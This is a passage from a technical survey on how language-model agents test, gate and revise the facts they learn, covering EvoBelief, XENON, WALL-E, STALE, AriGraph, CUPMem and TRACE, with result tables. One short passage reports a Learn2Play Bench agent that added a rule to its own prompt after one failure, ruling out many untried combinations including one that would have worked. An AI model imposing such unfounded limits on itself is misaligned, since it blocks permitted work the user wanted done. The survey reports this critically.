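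All the decisions would make sense if the filter required the error to fall, as the version in the agent does, or if the threshold were slightly above zero. Holt and colleagues don't mention using either in this test.

Requiring a fact to reduce the model's prediction error also has a drawback. From the density of holes given in the rules, the model might already predict that the agent will fall at (0,2). Adding "(0,2) is a hole" would then not reduce the error, and the filter would discard a true and important fact. The agent would have to rely on the model making the same correct guess every time.

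Raising the threshold causes a different problem, because the loss is averaged over the episode. In Episode 2, which has two moves, the fact about the hole brings a gain of about 1.08 if the model predicts the first move correctly. If the same fall came at the end of a 24-move episode, the gain would be 0.09. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore keep the fact after the short episode but drop it after the long one.

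Even if the published decisions are right, they show little about the agent's filter. They cover only four facts on one trajectory. Three of the four concern the square where the agent fell, and the evidence there is as direct as it can be. Holt and colleagues credit the result to the comparison with the recorded trajectory, the feature they say distinguishes the stronger version.

### Places the agent has not visited

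Replaying recorded moves can't test a fact about a square that none of them entered, because the fact should not change any prediction. The agent's filter should reject every such fact, and the stronger version should accept every new one.

In the case study, LWM-Planner's list gained six entries after Episodes 6, 7 and 11: two about the starting square and four about holes at squares the agent had never visited. The agent followed the same six-move route in all three episodes. Under the rule in the paper's main text, none of the six entries should have reached the list. Perhaps the filter was off, or the agent used the other tie rule. Or adding an irrelevant line to the prompt may have changed the wording of a prediction and happened to lower the error slightly, which would be enough for an entry to be accepted because the rule sets no minimum gain.

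All six entries were harmless, but the test would treat a guess that "(1,2) is a hole" the same way. If the extractor made that guess after Episode 1, before the agent had visited (1,2), the replay would produce a tie. The agent's filter would reject the guess, but the stronger version would accept it.

Splitting facts into small parts helps the filter reject unsupported claims. "(0,2) and (1,2) are holes" passes as a single statement because the first half explains the fall. If the filter tests the halves separately and requires a gain from each, it keeps "(0,2) is a hole" and rejects "(1,2) is a hole".

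A support test that uses only the log as its source should also reject guesses about unvisited squares. If the source includes the rules, the checker has to decide whether a 90% chance counts as support. VeriTrail accepts a claim that the text strongly implies, but that standard doesn't settle whether 90% is enough.

### Chance and coincidence

Suppose that a door opens four times in five. The agent tries it once, the door doesn't open, and the extractor proposes the fact "the door never opens". Without the fact, the model predicts that the door will open, which is wrong for that recorded step. With the fact, it predicts the step correctly, so the fact passes. The model's predictions for the door are then wrong four times in five, up from once in five.

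The stronger version's loss would also penalise the true fact more than a false one. If the model learns that the door opens four times in five, it might predict the average reward, 0.8. Its average absolute error would then be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Under the false fact "the door always opens", the model would predict 1, and the average error would be only 0.2, because absolute error here favours predicting the most likely outcome. Squared error would favour the true fact, with 0.16 against 0.2, but only over many attempts. After one attempt, the false fact would still have the lower error if the door opened, and the true fact would if it didn't.

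A coincidence can pass the filter in the same way. Suppose a door opens on a timer at the moment the agent picks up a lamp. "Picking up the lamp opens the door" and "the door opens on the fifth move" both improve the prediction for that step. If the filter tests each fact against the same starting list, it accepts both. If it adds facts one at a time, it accepts only the first one it tests, because that fact removes the error and leaves nothing for the other to improve. A careful support test would reject the claim about the lamp, because the log shows only that the door opened afterwards. But GPT-4o's inference about Harry's marriage was at least as far-fetched.

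Some facts correctly describe one episode and pass both tests, but are false in the next. An example is "the mug is in cupboard 1" in a simulation that rearranges the house for every task. The finished episode contains no evidence that the fact is temporary, so the system needs evidence from other episodes.

### A model that tests its own simulation

In LWM-Planner, the same language model writes the facts, predicts the steps with them, and later plans with them. The prediction test therefore measures how a fact affects this model's predictions, rather than whether the fact is true. A true fact brings no gain if the model ignores or misunderstands it, and a false fact passes if it leads the model to the right prediction. For example, the false fact "(0,2) is lava" would score nearly the same as the true fact "(0,2) is a hole", because both make the model predict a loss of 1 and the end of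 the episode.

The model's wording can also affect the score. "You fell into a hole at (0,2)" is a correct prediction, but it differs from the recorded sentence by more words than the wrong prediction "You are at (0,2) on ice". For a fall, the reward and ending terms outweigh this difference. On a safe move, the reward is 0 and the episode continues, so once the model predicts both correctly, only its wording can still change the loss. Holt and colleagues list this drift in wording among the agent's typical failures and suggest converting every prediction to a fixed template before comparing it.

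The loss also measures prediction only one step ahead. It has no term for the value of the next state, although the extraction prompt asks for facts that help to predict that value. In a text adventure, "the exit is out of reach without the rope" could keep the agent from dropping the rope. But the fact does not help to predict the next observation or the immediate reward after the rope is dropped. A filter that requires a gain would discard the fact unless the replayed episode included a failed attempt to reach the exit.

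## Requiring independent evidence before a fact may guide action

Support tests and prediction tests both compare a fact with the episode it came from. A coincidence, such as the lamp that seemed to open a door, can fit that episode perfectly. Later episodes could expose the coincidence, but only if the system keeps the claim long enough to check it against them. Until then, the system has to decide how it may use the claim.

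LWM-Planner lets every stored fact influence plans from the next episode on. A system can instead store a claim when it first arises but let it affect predictions or actions only after more evidence comes in. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this permission to guide a later prediction or plan "authority".

### The argument for waiting

The case for separating the two decisions has four premises:

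1. The event that suggested a claim is weak evidence for it, because the extractor wrote the claim to fit that event. A false claim will often fit it as well as a true one.
2. A stored claim that influences nothing does little harm beyond taking up space.
3. Acting on a false claim can do a lot of harm, and it can also hide the error. An agent that believes (1,2) is a hole never steps there to find out.
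4. Later evidence can expose many false claims, and collecting it costs less than acting on them would.

If all four hold, the system should store a claim early but wait for independent evidence before acting on it. The argument is weakest when a single observation is enough to establish a fact, as when an agent falls into a hole, and when further evidence is hard to get or never arrives.

Another design, described in *ConsistencyGate* (2026), uses a gate that accepts or rejects each candidate fact on extraction, before it enters the store. The gate's admission precision is the share of stored facts that are correct, and its admission recall is the share of correct candidates that it admits. A stricter gate tends to raise precision and lower recall, and a true fact that it rejects is lost unless the agent extracts it again. *MemGuard* (2026) instead keeps uncertain records in the store as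 provisional. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) points out that withholding a stored memory can also deprive the agent of useful information.

### How EvoBelief tests a claim

EvoBelief keeps the language model's weights fixed and maintains two records outside it. One describes the current situation, such as what the agent is holding, and EvoBelief clears it after each episode. The other contains claims about how the environment responds to actions, and it carries over from one episode to the next. Each of these claims has the form

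C ∧ A ⇒ Y

which means that if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y follows. In one claim from ALFWorld, C is that the agent is holding an object and standing at the open fridge, A is cooling the object with the fridge, and Y is that the object becomes cool. An agent can check a claim like this by setting up C, doing A and looking for Y.

Before each action, the frozen model predicts the result. EvoBelief forms a claim when the observation contradicts the prediction, or when the agent doesn't know something that would change its next action. It can store several rival claims about the same unexpected result. For example, if a chemical breaks down during heating, the cause might be the temperature, the heating time or the vessel.

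Evidence then comes either passively from ordinary work, when a later task happens to meet the condition and include the action, or actively from experiments. EvoBelief runs an experiment only if at least two plausible results would lead to different next actions, no validated rule already answers the question, and the agent can carry out the setup. The experiment's steps count against the task's budget.

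Before an experiment starts, EvoBelief specifies what would count as evidence for and against the claim, so that it can't reinterpret the claim afterwards to fit the result. A test can support the claim, produce a counterexample, or be inconclusive. It is inconclusive if the claim's condition never clearly held or the outcome was not visible. If all the rival claims predicted the same outcome, that outcome supports none of them. Several readings from one experimental design count as one test.

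A claim becomes a validated rule when

N_ep(S) ≥ τ_ep, N_bind(S) ≥ τ_bind and N_test(S) ≥ τ_test

S is the set of supporting observations. The three counts are the numbers of different episodes, different objects and independent tests in S, and each τ is a threshold set before the benchmark runs. For rules that carry over between episodes, Wang and colleagues require support from at least two episodes and at least two objects (or combinations of objects). At least one supporting observation must be independent of any decision that the claim influenced.

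The cooling rule shows how easily a claim can meet this requirement. EvoBelief formed the claim from cooling bread in episode 74, found support for it with lettuce in episode 76, and used it on a mug in task 79. The published trace lists no other evidence, so it seems that the event that suggested a claim can count as one of the two supports, and that the claim then needs only one later confirmation with a different object.

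Validated rules then affect decisions through program code. The model proposes actions without seeing the rules and predicts what each action would do. If a rule's condition holds and its evidence covers the objects involved, the code corrects the prediction, which can change the ranking of the actions or exclude one. The code can also chain several rules into a short plan. Because the model that proposes actions never reads the claims, an unvalidated claim cannot influence it, whereas one in LWM-Planner's prompt could.

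### Successes that do not count as support

The event that suggested a claim is not enough to establish it, partly because the way a system chooses these events can favor flukes. EvoBelief forms many of its claims after surprises, which are more likely than ordinary events to be flukes. Suppose a door opens on four attempts in five. An agent that concludes after one failure that the door never opens has a 20% chance of making this error, and requiring a second failure on an independent attempt cuts that chance to 4%.

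A success achieved by following a rule does not count as new support for that rule either. Suppose an agent has wrongly concluded that a door opens only if the agent is holding the lamp. It now picks up the lamp before every attempt, and the door opens every time. The agent never tries the door without the lamp, which would show that the rule is false. If these successes counted, an agent could grow more certain of a rule just by obeying it. EvoBelief records them for later analysis but does not add them to the rule's independent support.

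When a rule's condition holds but the predicted result doesn't follow, EvoBelief narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports and checks the thresholds again. If the cooling rule failed on a pan, for instance, it might still cover food. A rule that no longer meets the thresholds can't guide action, but EvoBelief keeps the rule's evidence so that later support can restore it. Wang and colleagues call this demotion. EvoBelief retires a rule only when repeated counterexamples have left it with no supporting evidence.

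An agent may discard a true rule because of a mistaken counterexample. In a pilot study, EvoBelief learned which soil nutrients make a seed grow, then retired a correct rule because nothing had grown. Growth also requires a seed in the soil, and the agent cannot see whether one is there. Wang and colleagues changed the system so that a missing plant counts against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough. In the final runs, this change kept 35 observations from counting as counterexamples too early.

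### Results in the household simulation

On ALFWorld, Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with a frozen world model, which uses the same language model to propose actions and predict results but has no learned rules. They also ran WorldEvolver, the system that withholds low-confidence predictions. Each agent tried each of 134 tasks once. In half the settings, it could also look up recorded transitions from earlier episodes. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

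| Model | Earlier transitions available | Frozen world model | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 42.5 | 35.1 | 66.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 57.5 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 44.8 | 61.9 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 55.2 | 72.4 | 76.9 |

EvoBelief's lead over the frozen model is clear in all four rows. Its lead over WorldEvolver in the last row could be due to chance, because the 95% interval runs from −3 to 13 percentage points.

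In the mug task, the frozen model's agent tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen. Nothing happened, and the agent did not recover within the limit of 50 decisions. With the cooling rule, EvoBelief's agent walked to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions. Across the four settings, validated rules changed 1,115 decisions. The next observation fully confirmed the predicted effect in 907 of them. Most of the others were inconclusive because the agent could not see inside the closed container it had reached.

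EvoBelief ran no experiments on ALFWorld, so all its evidence there was passive. With Haiku and no stored transitions, it formed only 12 claims and ended with 10 validated rules, mostly about basic actions such as taking, opening and heating. Apparently, few of the claims were false, so the gate had little to reject.

EvoBelief's gate was also tested on easier input than it would get in LWM-Planner, because the rules it checked came from program code rather than from a language model writing free text. The code derived them from structured records of what changed after each action and, in the scientific tasks, fitted them to measurements. None of EvoBelief's benchmarks shows how well the gate would handle invented or misread facts from an extractor like LWM-Planner's.

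### When the right key silently changes

MiniGrid is a set of small grid games. In the versions that Wang and colleagues used, the agent has 24 steps to unlock a door, enter the next room and lift a box. There are three keys. The red one matches the door but never works. The blue one works for the first 20 episodes and the green one for the next 20, and nothing announces the switch. Two of the three versions add another hidden rule. These are the success rates before and after the switch, in per cent, with Haiku 4.5:

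| Hidden rule besides the key | Frozen world model | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 → 50 | 20 → 27 | 83 → 78 |
| The box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 95 |
| The key only unlocks the door; a second, empty-handed try opens it | 2 → 0 | 7 → 17 | 78 → 82 |

The results in the last two rows come from game boards that Wang and colleagues used while building the system. On new boards for those two versions, EvoBelief solved 69.6% of episodes and the frozen model solved 1.3%.

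In one run, the rule about the blue key failed in episodes 21 and 22, and EvoBelief stopped using it. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, and in episode 26 an experiment validated a rule about the green key.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of EvoBelief to find out which ones mattered. They used two sets of boards, so each result needs comparing with the full system on the same set:

| Boards | Version | Episodes solved |
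|---|---|---|
| Development set | Full system | 79.2% |
| Development set | No experiments | 0.4% |
| Separate test set | Full system | 69.6% |
| Separate test set | Rules may guide action after one support | 68.3% |
| Separate test set | Rules validated but never used in plans | 57.1% |

Without experiments, the agent solved one episode in 240. The crucial rules never gained independent support, so the gate kept the agent from acting on them. Nobody reported results with both the experiments and the gate removed, so the gate may account for part of this poor result.

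In the most direct test of this principle so far, Wang and colleagues removed the requirement for independent confirmation. The agent succeeded in only three fewer of 240 episodes, which they report as a null result. They point out that the game is deterministic. If an action always has the same result under the same conditions, a second observation adds little.

The last row shows that experiments helped even when the agent never executed a plan based on validated rules. When the agent picks up the right key and opens the door as an experiment, it also completes most of the task. Some of EvoBelief's advantage in MiniGrid therefore comes from systematic exploration rather than from caution about what it believes.

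### Predicting a result before seeing it

DiscoveryWorld simulates scientific investigations. In its Reactor Lab, the agent has to tune a reactor to within 2 hertz of a frequency that depends on a property of a crystal, and it must work out which property and what formula links the two. Each investigation is one long episode, so EvoBelief can't wait for a second episode before validating a law. It instead validates the law after a single test on a crystal that it did not use to fit the law, with the prediction fixed in advance.

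In one case, the fitted law was f = 104.99c + 107.25, where f is the frequency and c is a spectrometer reading. For a new crystal with a reading of 30.50, EvoBelief predicted 3,309.5 hertz, and the reactor started at 3,310. A false law would probably fail such a precise test, so this one success is much stronger evidence than one success at opening a door.

With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 normal tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, while ReAct, WorldEvolver and DiscoveryWorld's own agent completed none. On the nutrient tasks, EvoBelief completed 9 of 12 normal tasks and 10 of 12 harder ones, while the best competitors completed 6 and 9. The gaps on the nutrient tasks could be due to chance because there were so few tasks.

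### Acting on a guess until it fails

XENON, an agent for the building game Minecraft, takes nearly the opposite approach. It immediately acts on the language model's guesses about which items it needs to make something and whether to mine, craft or smelt it. It replaces guesses when they fail, and its only feedback is whether an attempt succeeded.

*Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a model asked to correct itself often repeated the same error. In one example, the model had guessed that an iron nugget requires iron ore and a crafting table, when the correct ingredient is an iron ingot. After being told in the prompt that this had failed and asked for a new list, the model returned the same two items.

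XENON therefore leaves the correction to an algorithm, which counts the successes S and failures F of each action for each item. It rules an action out when

F ≥ S + 2

XENON rules out an action that has never worked after two failures, but keeps one that has worked three times until it has failed five times. The margin is there because a correct action can fail when it is carried out badly. Once all three actions are ruled out, which takes at least six failures, XENON treats the list of required items as wrong. It takes a new list from similarly named items that it has already made, and starts counting again. When it obtains the item, it replaces the guessed list with the items it actually used.

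Lee and colleagues compared this with self-correction in a text version of Minecraft, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model. The table gives the percentage of 67 items for which the agent learned the right ingredients. For the last column, the researchers changed some of the game's recipes and actions so that the model's prior knowledge was wrong.

| What corrects the ingredients | What corrects the actions | Original game | Altered game |
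|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 97 | 97 |
| Algorithm | Language model | 93 | 12 |
| Language model | Algorithm | 57 | 29 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 46 | 11 |

Self-correction worked for actions in the original game but failed almost completely in the altered one. In a cooking game, XENON succeeded every time, while a self-correcting agent succeeded 75% of the time. Stronger models may well correct themselves better, but these results are a reason not to let a model decide alone whether it has fixed its own error.

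Acting first suits Minecraft because a failed attempt mostly wastes time. It also relies on the agent trying its guesses. XENON would not discover that an item is easy to obtain if it never tried to make that item.

### Keeping the rules that fix the most errors

WALL-E selects rules without waiting for new evidence. Its language model predicts whether each recorded action will succeed, and the system collects the wrong predictions. A model then writes rules, such as "making something fails if no table is nearby", and turns them into code. WALL-E keeps a small set of rules that together correct as many of those predictions as possible.

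WALL-E picks rules greedily, each time taking the one that corrects the most remaining errors. If rule A corrects errors 1, 2 and 3, rule B corrects 3 and 4, and rule C corrects 2 and 3, it takes A first. It then takes B, which also corrects error 4, and drops C, which corrects nothing new. The original version, *WALL-E* (2024), also discards any rule that makes a wrong prediction about a recorded action.

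*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested selection among learned rules in Mars, a survival game with altered rules. The agent's average reward was 6.7 with selection and 1.5 without it. An agent with no learned rules scored 3.6, so the unfiltered rules were worse than none. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to noisy and conflicting rules. This is better evidence for filtering than EvoBelief's ablation, but the filter doesn't require independent confirmation of the rules it keeps.

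WALL-E could still accept a coincidence. For example, "Picking up the lamp opens the door" corrects a prediction in the same trajectory that suggested it, so WALL-E would keep it until a counterexample was recorded. The 98% success rate that Zhou and colleagues report on ALFWorld does not settle whether this matters, because WALL-E 2.0 reached it after four rounds of learning with a different model, while EvoBelief had one attempt at each task.

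### Experiments cost steps

An agent that uses its time to check facts may not finish its work. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, measured this with EnvProbe, an agent that can use a step to look up the true value of one of its beliefs. It chooses which belief to check using a score based partly on how uncertain it reports being. When reported uncertainty was removed from the score, the agent's beliefs about a set of software tools were more accurate (49% correct instead of 43%), but it completed only 8.2% of tasks instead of 20.5%.

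Self-reported uncertainty is a poor guide to which beliefs are false, though. An agent that checks only the beliefs it doubts will miss the false ones it is confident in.

Experiments are worthwhile when the agent can reuse the results. In MiniGrid, EvoBelief used about four of its 24 steps per episode for experiments, mostly early on, and applied the resulting rules in many episodes. It made 98 model calls per episode, compared with 178 for the frozen model, which used all its steps every time. If the agent will do a task only once, the same experiments might take more steps and model calls than they save.

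Some experiments, such as stepping onto an unknown square of the frozen lake, are dangerous. Wang and colleagues tested EvoBelief only in simulations. They suggest requiring explicit risk limits or human approval for experiments with costly or irreversible effects.

### Rare facts may never qualify

If a situation comes up once in 50 episodes, an agent that relies on passive evidence will need about 100 episodes to get two supporting observations. The rule might be most useful in those rare situations.

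A related problem is that a fact about a single object cannot be confirmed on a second one. For example, "(0,2) is a hole" concerns only one square. The agent could fall there again in another episode, but the first fall already showed that the square is a hole. Requiring a second fall for each of the five holes that LWM-Planner found this way would have taken five more episodes without giving it any new information.

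EvoBelief can use direct observations without validating them, but only until the episode ends, when it clears its record of the current situation. This works in MiniGrid, where the layout usually changes between episodes. On the frozen lake, where the board stays the same, EvoBelief would discard the facts that LWM-Planner needs most. There, a better rule would let direct observations carry over to the next episode and apply the waiting period only to claims that go beyond what the agent saw. The agent would then have to know that the layout stays the same, which is itself a claim about the environment.

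### Two supports say little about chance

When results vary by chance, two successes are weak evidence. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies the statistical rule of three to agents' conversations. After n cases without an exception, the rule puts the true rate of exceptions below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a rule fails less than 10% of the time therefore takes about 30 successes in a row. The approximation breaks down for two cases, but an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 78% on the failure rate after two successes.

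Wang and colleagues acknowledge that chance effects call for statistical tests instead of fixed counts, and their own results may show why. In five of the 24 Reactor Lab tasks, the crystal property that mattered was a radiation reading with random background noise, and EvoBelief validated no law in any of them.

POPPER, the system in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), gives each experiment an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 if the claim under test is false. A high score is therefore evidence for the claim. The agent can multiply the scores from successive experiments and stop when the product reaches 20. If the claim is false, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however the agent decides when to stop.

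Suppose the claim is that a door opens more than half the time, and the agent suspects that the true rate is 80%. Each time the door opens, the agent multiplies the score by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Each time it stays shut, the agent multiplies the score by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Seven openings in a row bring the score to 27, which is enough to accept the claim. If one attempt fails, the agent needs nine openings. With a fixed threshold of two, the agent would have accepted the claim after the second opening, but it would also accept the claim 25% of the time for a door that opens only half the time.

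### Waiting to believe a warning

Requiring independent evidence is least attractive when the unconfirmed claim is a warning. Wang and colleagues illustrate their rule with a compound that decomposed at 90 °C. They write that one spoiled batch is not enough, and that the claim must hold for a different batch in a later episode before it may guide heating decisions. Until then, an agent that follows the rule can't use the warning when it decides how to heat the compound, so it may well spoil the second batch.

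Whether to heed an unconfirmed warning depends on what each mistake would cost. If p is the probability that the warning is true, L is the loss from ignoring a true warning, and c is the cost of taking the precaution, the agent should take it when

pL > c

If a burn is 100 times as bad as the trouble of putting on a glove, a 2% chance that the pan is hot is enough reason to wear one, so it would be absurd to require two confirmed burns first.

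But exempting all warnings from the gate would bring back the errors that are hardest to correct. On the frozen lake, EvoBelief's threshold would stop the false warning about (1,2) from influencing the plan, so the agent could cross that square and reach the goal. The threshold would also let the agent fall into the real hole at (0,2) a second time.

In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), an agent running Claude Opus 5 with a method called EvoTest played a game about combining ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, the agent added a rule to its own prompt against trying many other combinations, one of which would have worked. Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the interactions behind it, so that an agent can see when a rule rests on little evidence and revise it.

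A compromise is to let a single failure block only what the agent tried. After one failed mixture, the agent would avoid that mixture under the same conditions. It would store the broader claim about similar mixtures, but the claim could not guide action until the agent had tried some of them. On the frozen lake, a fall at (0,2) would immediately block that square, but a guess about (1,2) would not block any square.

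## Noticing that a stored fact no longer holds

A fact can pass every test before the agent stores it and become false later, such as when someone moves a mug or unlocks a drawer. The agent then has to notice that new information conflicts with the stored fact and stop acting on that fact. Language models often fail at each of these steps, and a system that notices the conflict may still act on the old fact.

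### Explicit and implicit conflicts

In an explicit conflict, a new statement denies the old one. If the store contains "the drawer is locked" and the agent reads "the drawer is no longer locked", it only has to compare the two sentences to find the conflict. In an implicit conflict, a new observation makes the old fact false without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan the user's commute around a bike.

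Their definition has two conditions. The first is

mₙ ⊨_K ¬vₒ(a)

Here vₒ(a) is the value that an old message supports for attribute a, such as "by bike" for the user's commute. The formula means that the new message mₙ, together with general knowledge K, implies that this value no longer holds. The second condition is that no message since the old one explicitly denies the value, corrects it or marks it as out of date.

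A conflict between two messages is co-referential if both concern the same attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. A conflict is propagated if a change in one attribute undermines another, as when a broken leg undermines a stored fact about the user's commute. In a household simulation, finding the mug in the sink directly contradicts "the mug is in cupboard 1". Finding that the power is off contradicts "the fridge cools food", but an agent will notice this only if it connects fridges with electricity.

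"Implies" is too strong for many real cases, since the user with the Portland apartment may have kept the one in Seattle. In another of Chao and colleagues' examples, someone who had settled in Portland mentions relentless dry heat and a scorpion in a boot. The expected conclusion is that this person has left Portland, but they could be on holiday. A detector therefore has to judge how likely it is that the stored fact has changed.

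The agent also has to leave alone stored facts that share a topic with new information but do not conflict with it. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel plan with an 8:00 pickup from a hotel and a 9:00 train. If the train moves to 9:30, the pickup still gets the travellers there in time. If the travellers change hotels, the pickup is wrong because the car will go to the old address.

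### How AriGraph finds outdated links

AriGraph is a memory for agents that play text games, where the world changes as the player acts. Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues, in *AriGraph*, presented it at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2025. It stores each fact as a triplet of two objects and a relation, such as "kitchen, contains, broom", and triplets that share an object form a graph. After each observation, it does the following:

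1. A language model extracts new triplets from the text.
2. The program collects every stored triplet that involves an object in the new ones.
3. A language model compares the two lists and picks out stored triplets that a new one replaces.
4. The program deletes those and adds the new triplets. It keeps the full text of the observation separately.

When the player opens a red locker, "red locker, is, open" replaces "red locker, is, closed". One new triplet can also replace several old ones. If the player picks up the broom, "broom, is in, inventory" replaces both "kitchen, contains, broom" and "broom, is on, floor".

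The extended version, *AriGraph* (2024), includes the prompt for the comparison. It instructs the model to replace a triplet only if the new one covers the same aspect of the same thing, and to keep the old one when unsure. For example, "brush, is in, art class" should not replace "brush, used for, painting". This protects correct facts but also keeps doubtful ones.

The second step limits which conflicts the system can find. The system would not compare a new triplet about a power cut with "fridge, used for, cooling", because the two have no object in common. It also has difficulty with objects that disappear. If another character takes the broom while the player is away, the next description of the kitchen leaves the broom out. The system compares the old triplet that places the broom in the kitchen with the new ones, because it involves the kitchen, but none of them contradicts it, so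 under the prompt's rules it should stay.

Anokhin and colleagues' agent solved a treasure hunt in about fifty steps, while agents with the same planner and other kinds of memory never finished it. This shows that the memory as a whole is useful, but not how well the agent detects outdated facts, because the researchers did not measure the memory graph's accuracy. They tracked only how fast the graph grew and changed, explaining that it is very hard to compare it with a true graph because the same facts can be worded and linked in many ways.

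### STALE

STALE, from May 2026, measures how well systems handle implicit conflicts in conversations. It has 400 scenarios, half with co-referential conflicts and half with propagated ones. For each scenario, a language model generated a fictional person and a statement about an everyday attribute of that person, such as a commute, a pet or a bedtime. Another model generated a later statement that undermines the first without denying it. An automatic check rejected pairs that were implausible, too obvious or not really in conflict, and members of the research team reviewed and edited the rest.

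Chao and colleagues then turned each statement into a short conversation and placed the two among 48 unrelated ones. They filtered out unrelated conversations that might bear on the changed attribute. The resulting history is about 150,000 tokens long, and each scenario comes with three tests:

- State resolution asks directly whether the old fact still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
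- Premise resistance presupposes the old fact, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. A correct answer challenges the premise or takes account of the change.
- Implicit policy adaptation is an ordinary request, such as asking for a commute plan for the week. A correct answer avoids the bike without any reminder.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for selected systems. The memory systems LightMem, Mem0, Zep and CUPMem all ran on GPT-4o-mini.

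| System | Recognises change: co-referential | Recognises change: propagated | Resists premise: co-referential | Resists premise: propagated | Adapts: co-referential | Adapts: propagated | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
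| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of any existing system, 55.2%. It recognised 92% of the co-referential changes when asked directly, but resisted the outdated premise in only 30% of the same scenarios. In at least 62% of the scenarios, it answered the direct question correctly but accepted the outdated premise. This doesn't prove that the model detected the change and ignored it, because each question was asked separately and a request for a maintenance plan does little to prompt a search of a long history for an injury.

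Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers. On a sample of 240, it agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time and passed only two of the 133 answers they had failed. It was stricter on adaptation, rejecting seven answers that they accepted, so the adaptation scores may be slightly too low. The scenarios are simpler than real life because each history contains only one change.

### Retrieving the correction without acting on it

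LightMem did best among the existing memory systems, so Chao and colleagues examined its errors. The 20 entries that LightMem retrieved included the new information for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions. When they did, LightMem still got 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the false-premise questions wrong. For the requests that tested adaptation, it retrieved the new information 68% of the time and failed 79% of those cases.

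Part of the problem is that LightMem rarely updates outdated entries when it stores new information. In 60.5% of cases, the outdated entry was among the three it retrieved for comparison. But LightMem identified only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update, so the old and new entries usually both remained in memory.

In one scenario, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. The system correctly said the user had moved when asked whether they still lived in Seattle. But when asked for Seattle neighbourhood resources, it ranked the old Seattle entry first and no Austin entry higher than tenth, and began its answer with advice about Seattle.

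Chao and colleagues describe this as a gap between retrieving evidence and basing the answer on it. But the failure rates cover more than one problem. A model can have both entries in its prompt without detecting that they conflict, which would explain many of the wrong answers to direct questions. It can also detect the conflict in one context and still follow the old entry in another, as with Seattle.

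### CUPMem settles conflicts when information arrives

CUPMem, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built in response, decides what to do with old entries before anyone asks a question. It files entries under ten areas of life, such as health or transport, each divided into smaller slots. When a new conversation suggests a change, CUPMem collects old entries from the areas the change directly concerns and from others it might affect. For example, an injury leads it to check transport entries. It also checks a limited number of entries from elsewhere.

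A language model then decides whether to keep each old entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. The last option suits the example of the broken leg, since the user can't cycle to work but hasn't mentioned another way of getting there. When a question comes in, CUPMem checks the question's assumptions and answers using entries that are still active.

With the same language model, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with the largest gain in resisting false premises. It recognised about 90% of the changes but adapted unprompted in only 32% of co-referential and 43% of propagated scenarios, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Marking an entry as stale doesn't ensure that the model works out what the change means for a new request.

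CUPMem cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. CUPMem's scheme also covers only personal circumstances, so an agent in a game or software system would need a different one.

### TRACE proposes conflicts broadly, then checks them

TRACE, from September 2026, deals with an agent that leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the shared situation. Its notes were right when it left, and TRACE decides which of them it may still use:

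1. It removes entries that the records explicitly mark as replaced, revoked or expired.
2. A language model looks for later observations that might undermine each remaining entry. It proposes pairs generously, because later steps can reject a false alarm but can't recover a conflict that nobody proposed.
3. In a separate call, a model reads the original observations behind each pair, in order, and judges whether the later one rules out using the earlier one now. A shared topic is not enough.
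4. TRACE checks the surviving entries for permission, relevance and source. It releases a selection only if the selection covers what the returning agent's task requires.

With a Qwen model on STALE's 200 propagated scenarios, the second step proposed 5,610 pairs and the third step, the verifier, accepted 385 of them (6.9%). This rate measures how selective the verifier was, but not how many real conflicts it missed.

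Xiong and colleagues compared TRACE with five other ways of handling the returning agent's memory, including either restoring all its old notes or discarding them all. The next table gives the average percentage score on STALE's three tests for those scenarios.

| Model | Best of the five other methods | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.0 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 88.8 |
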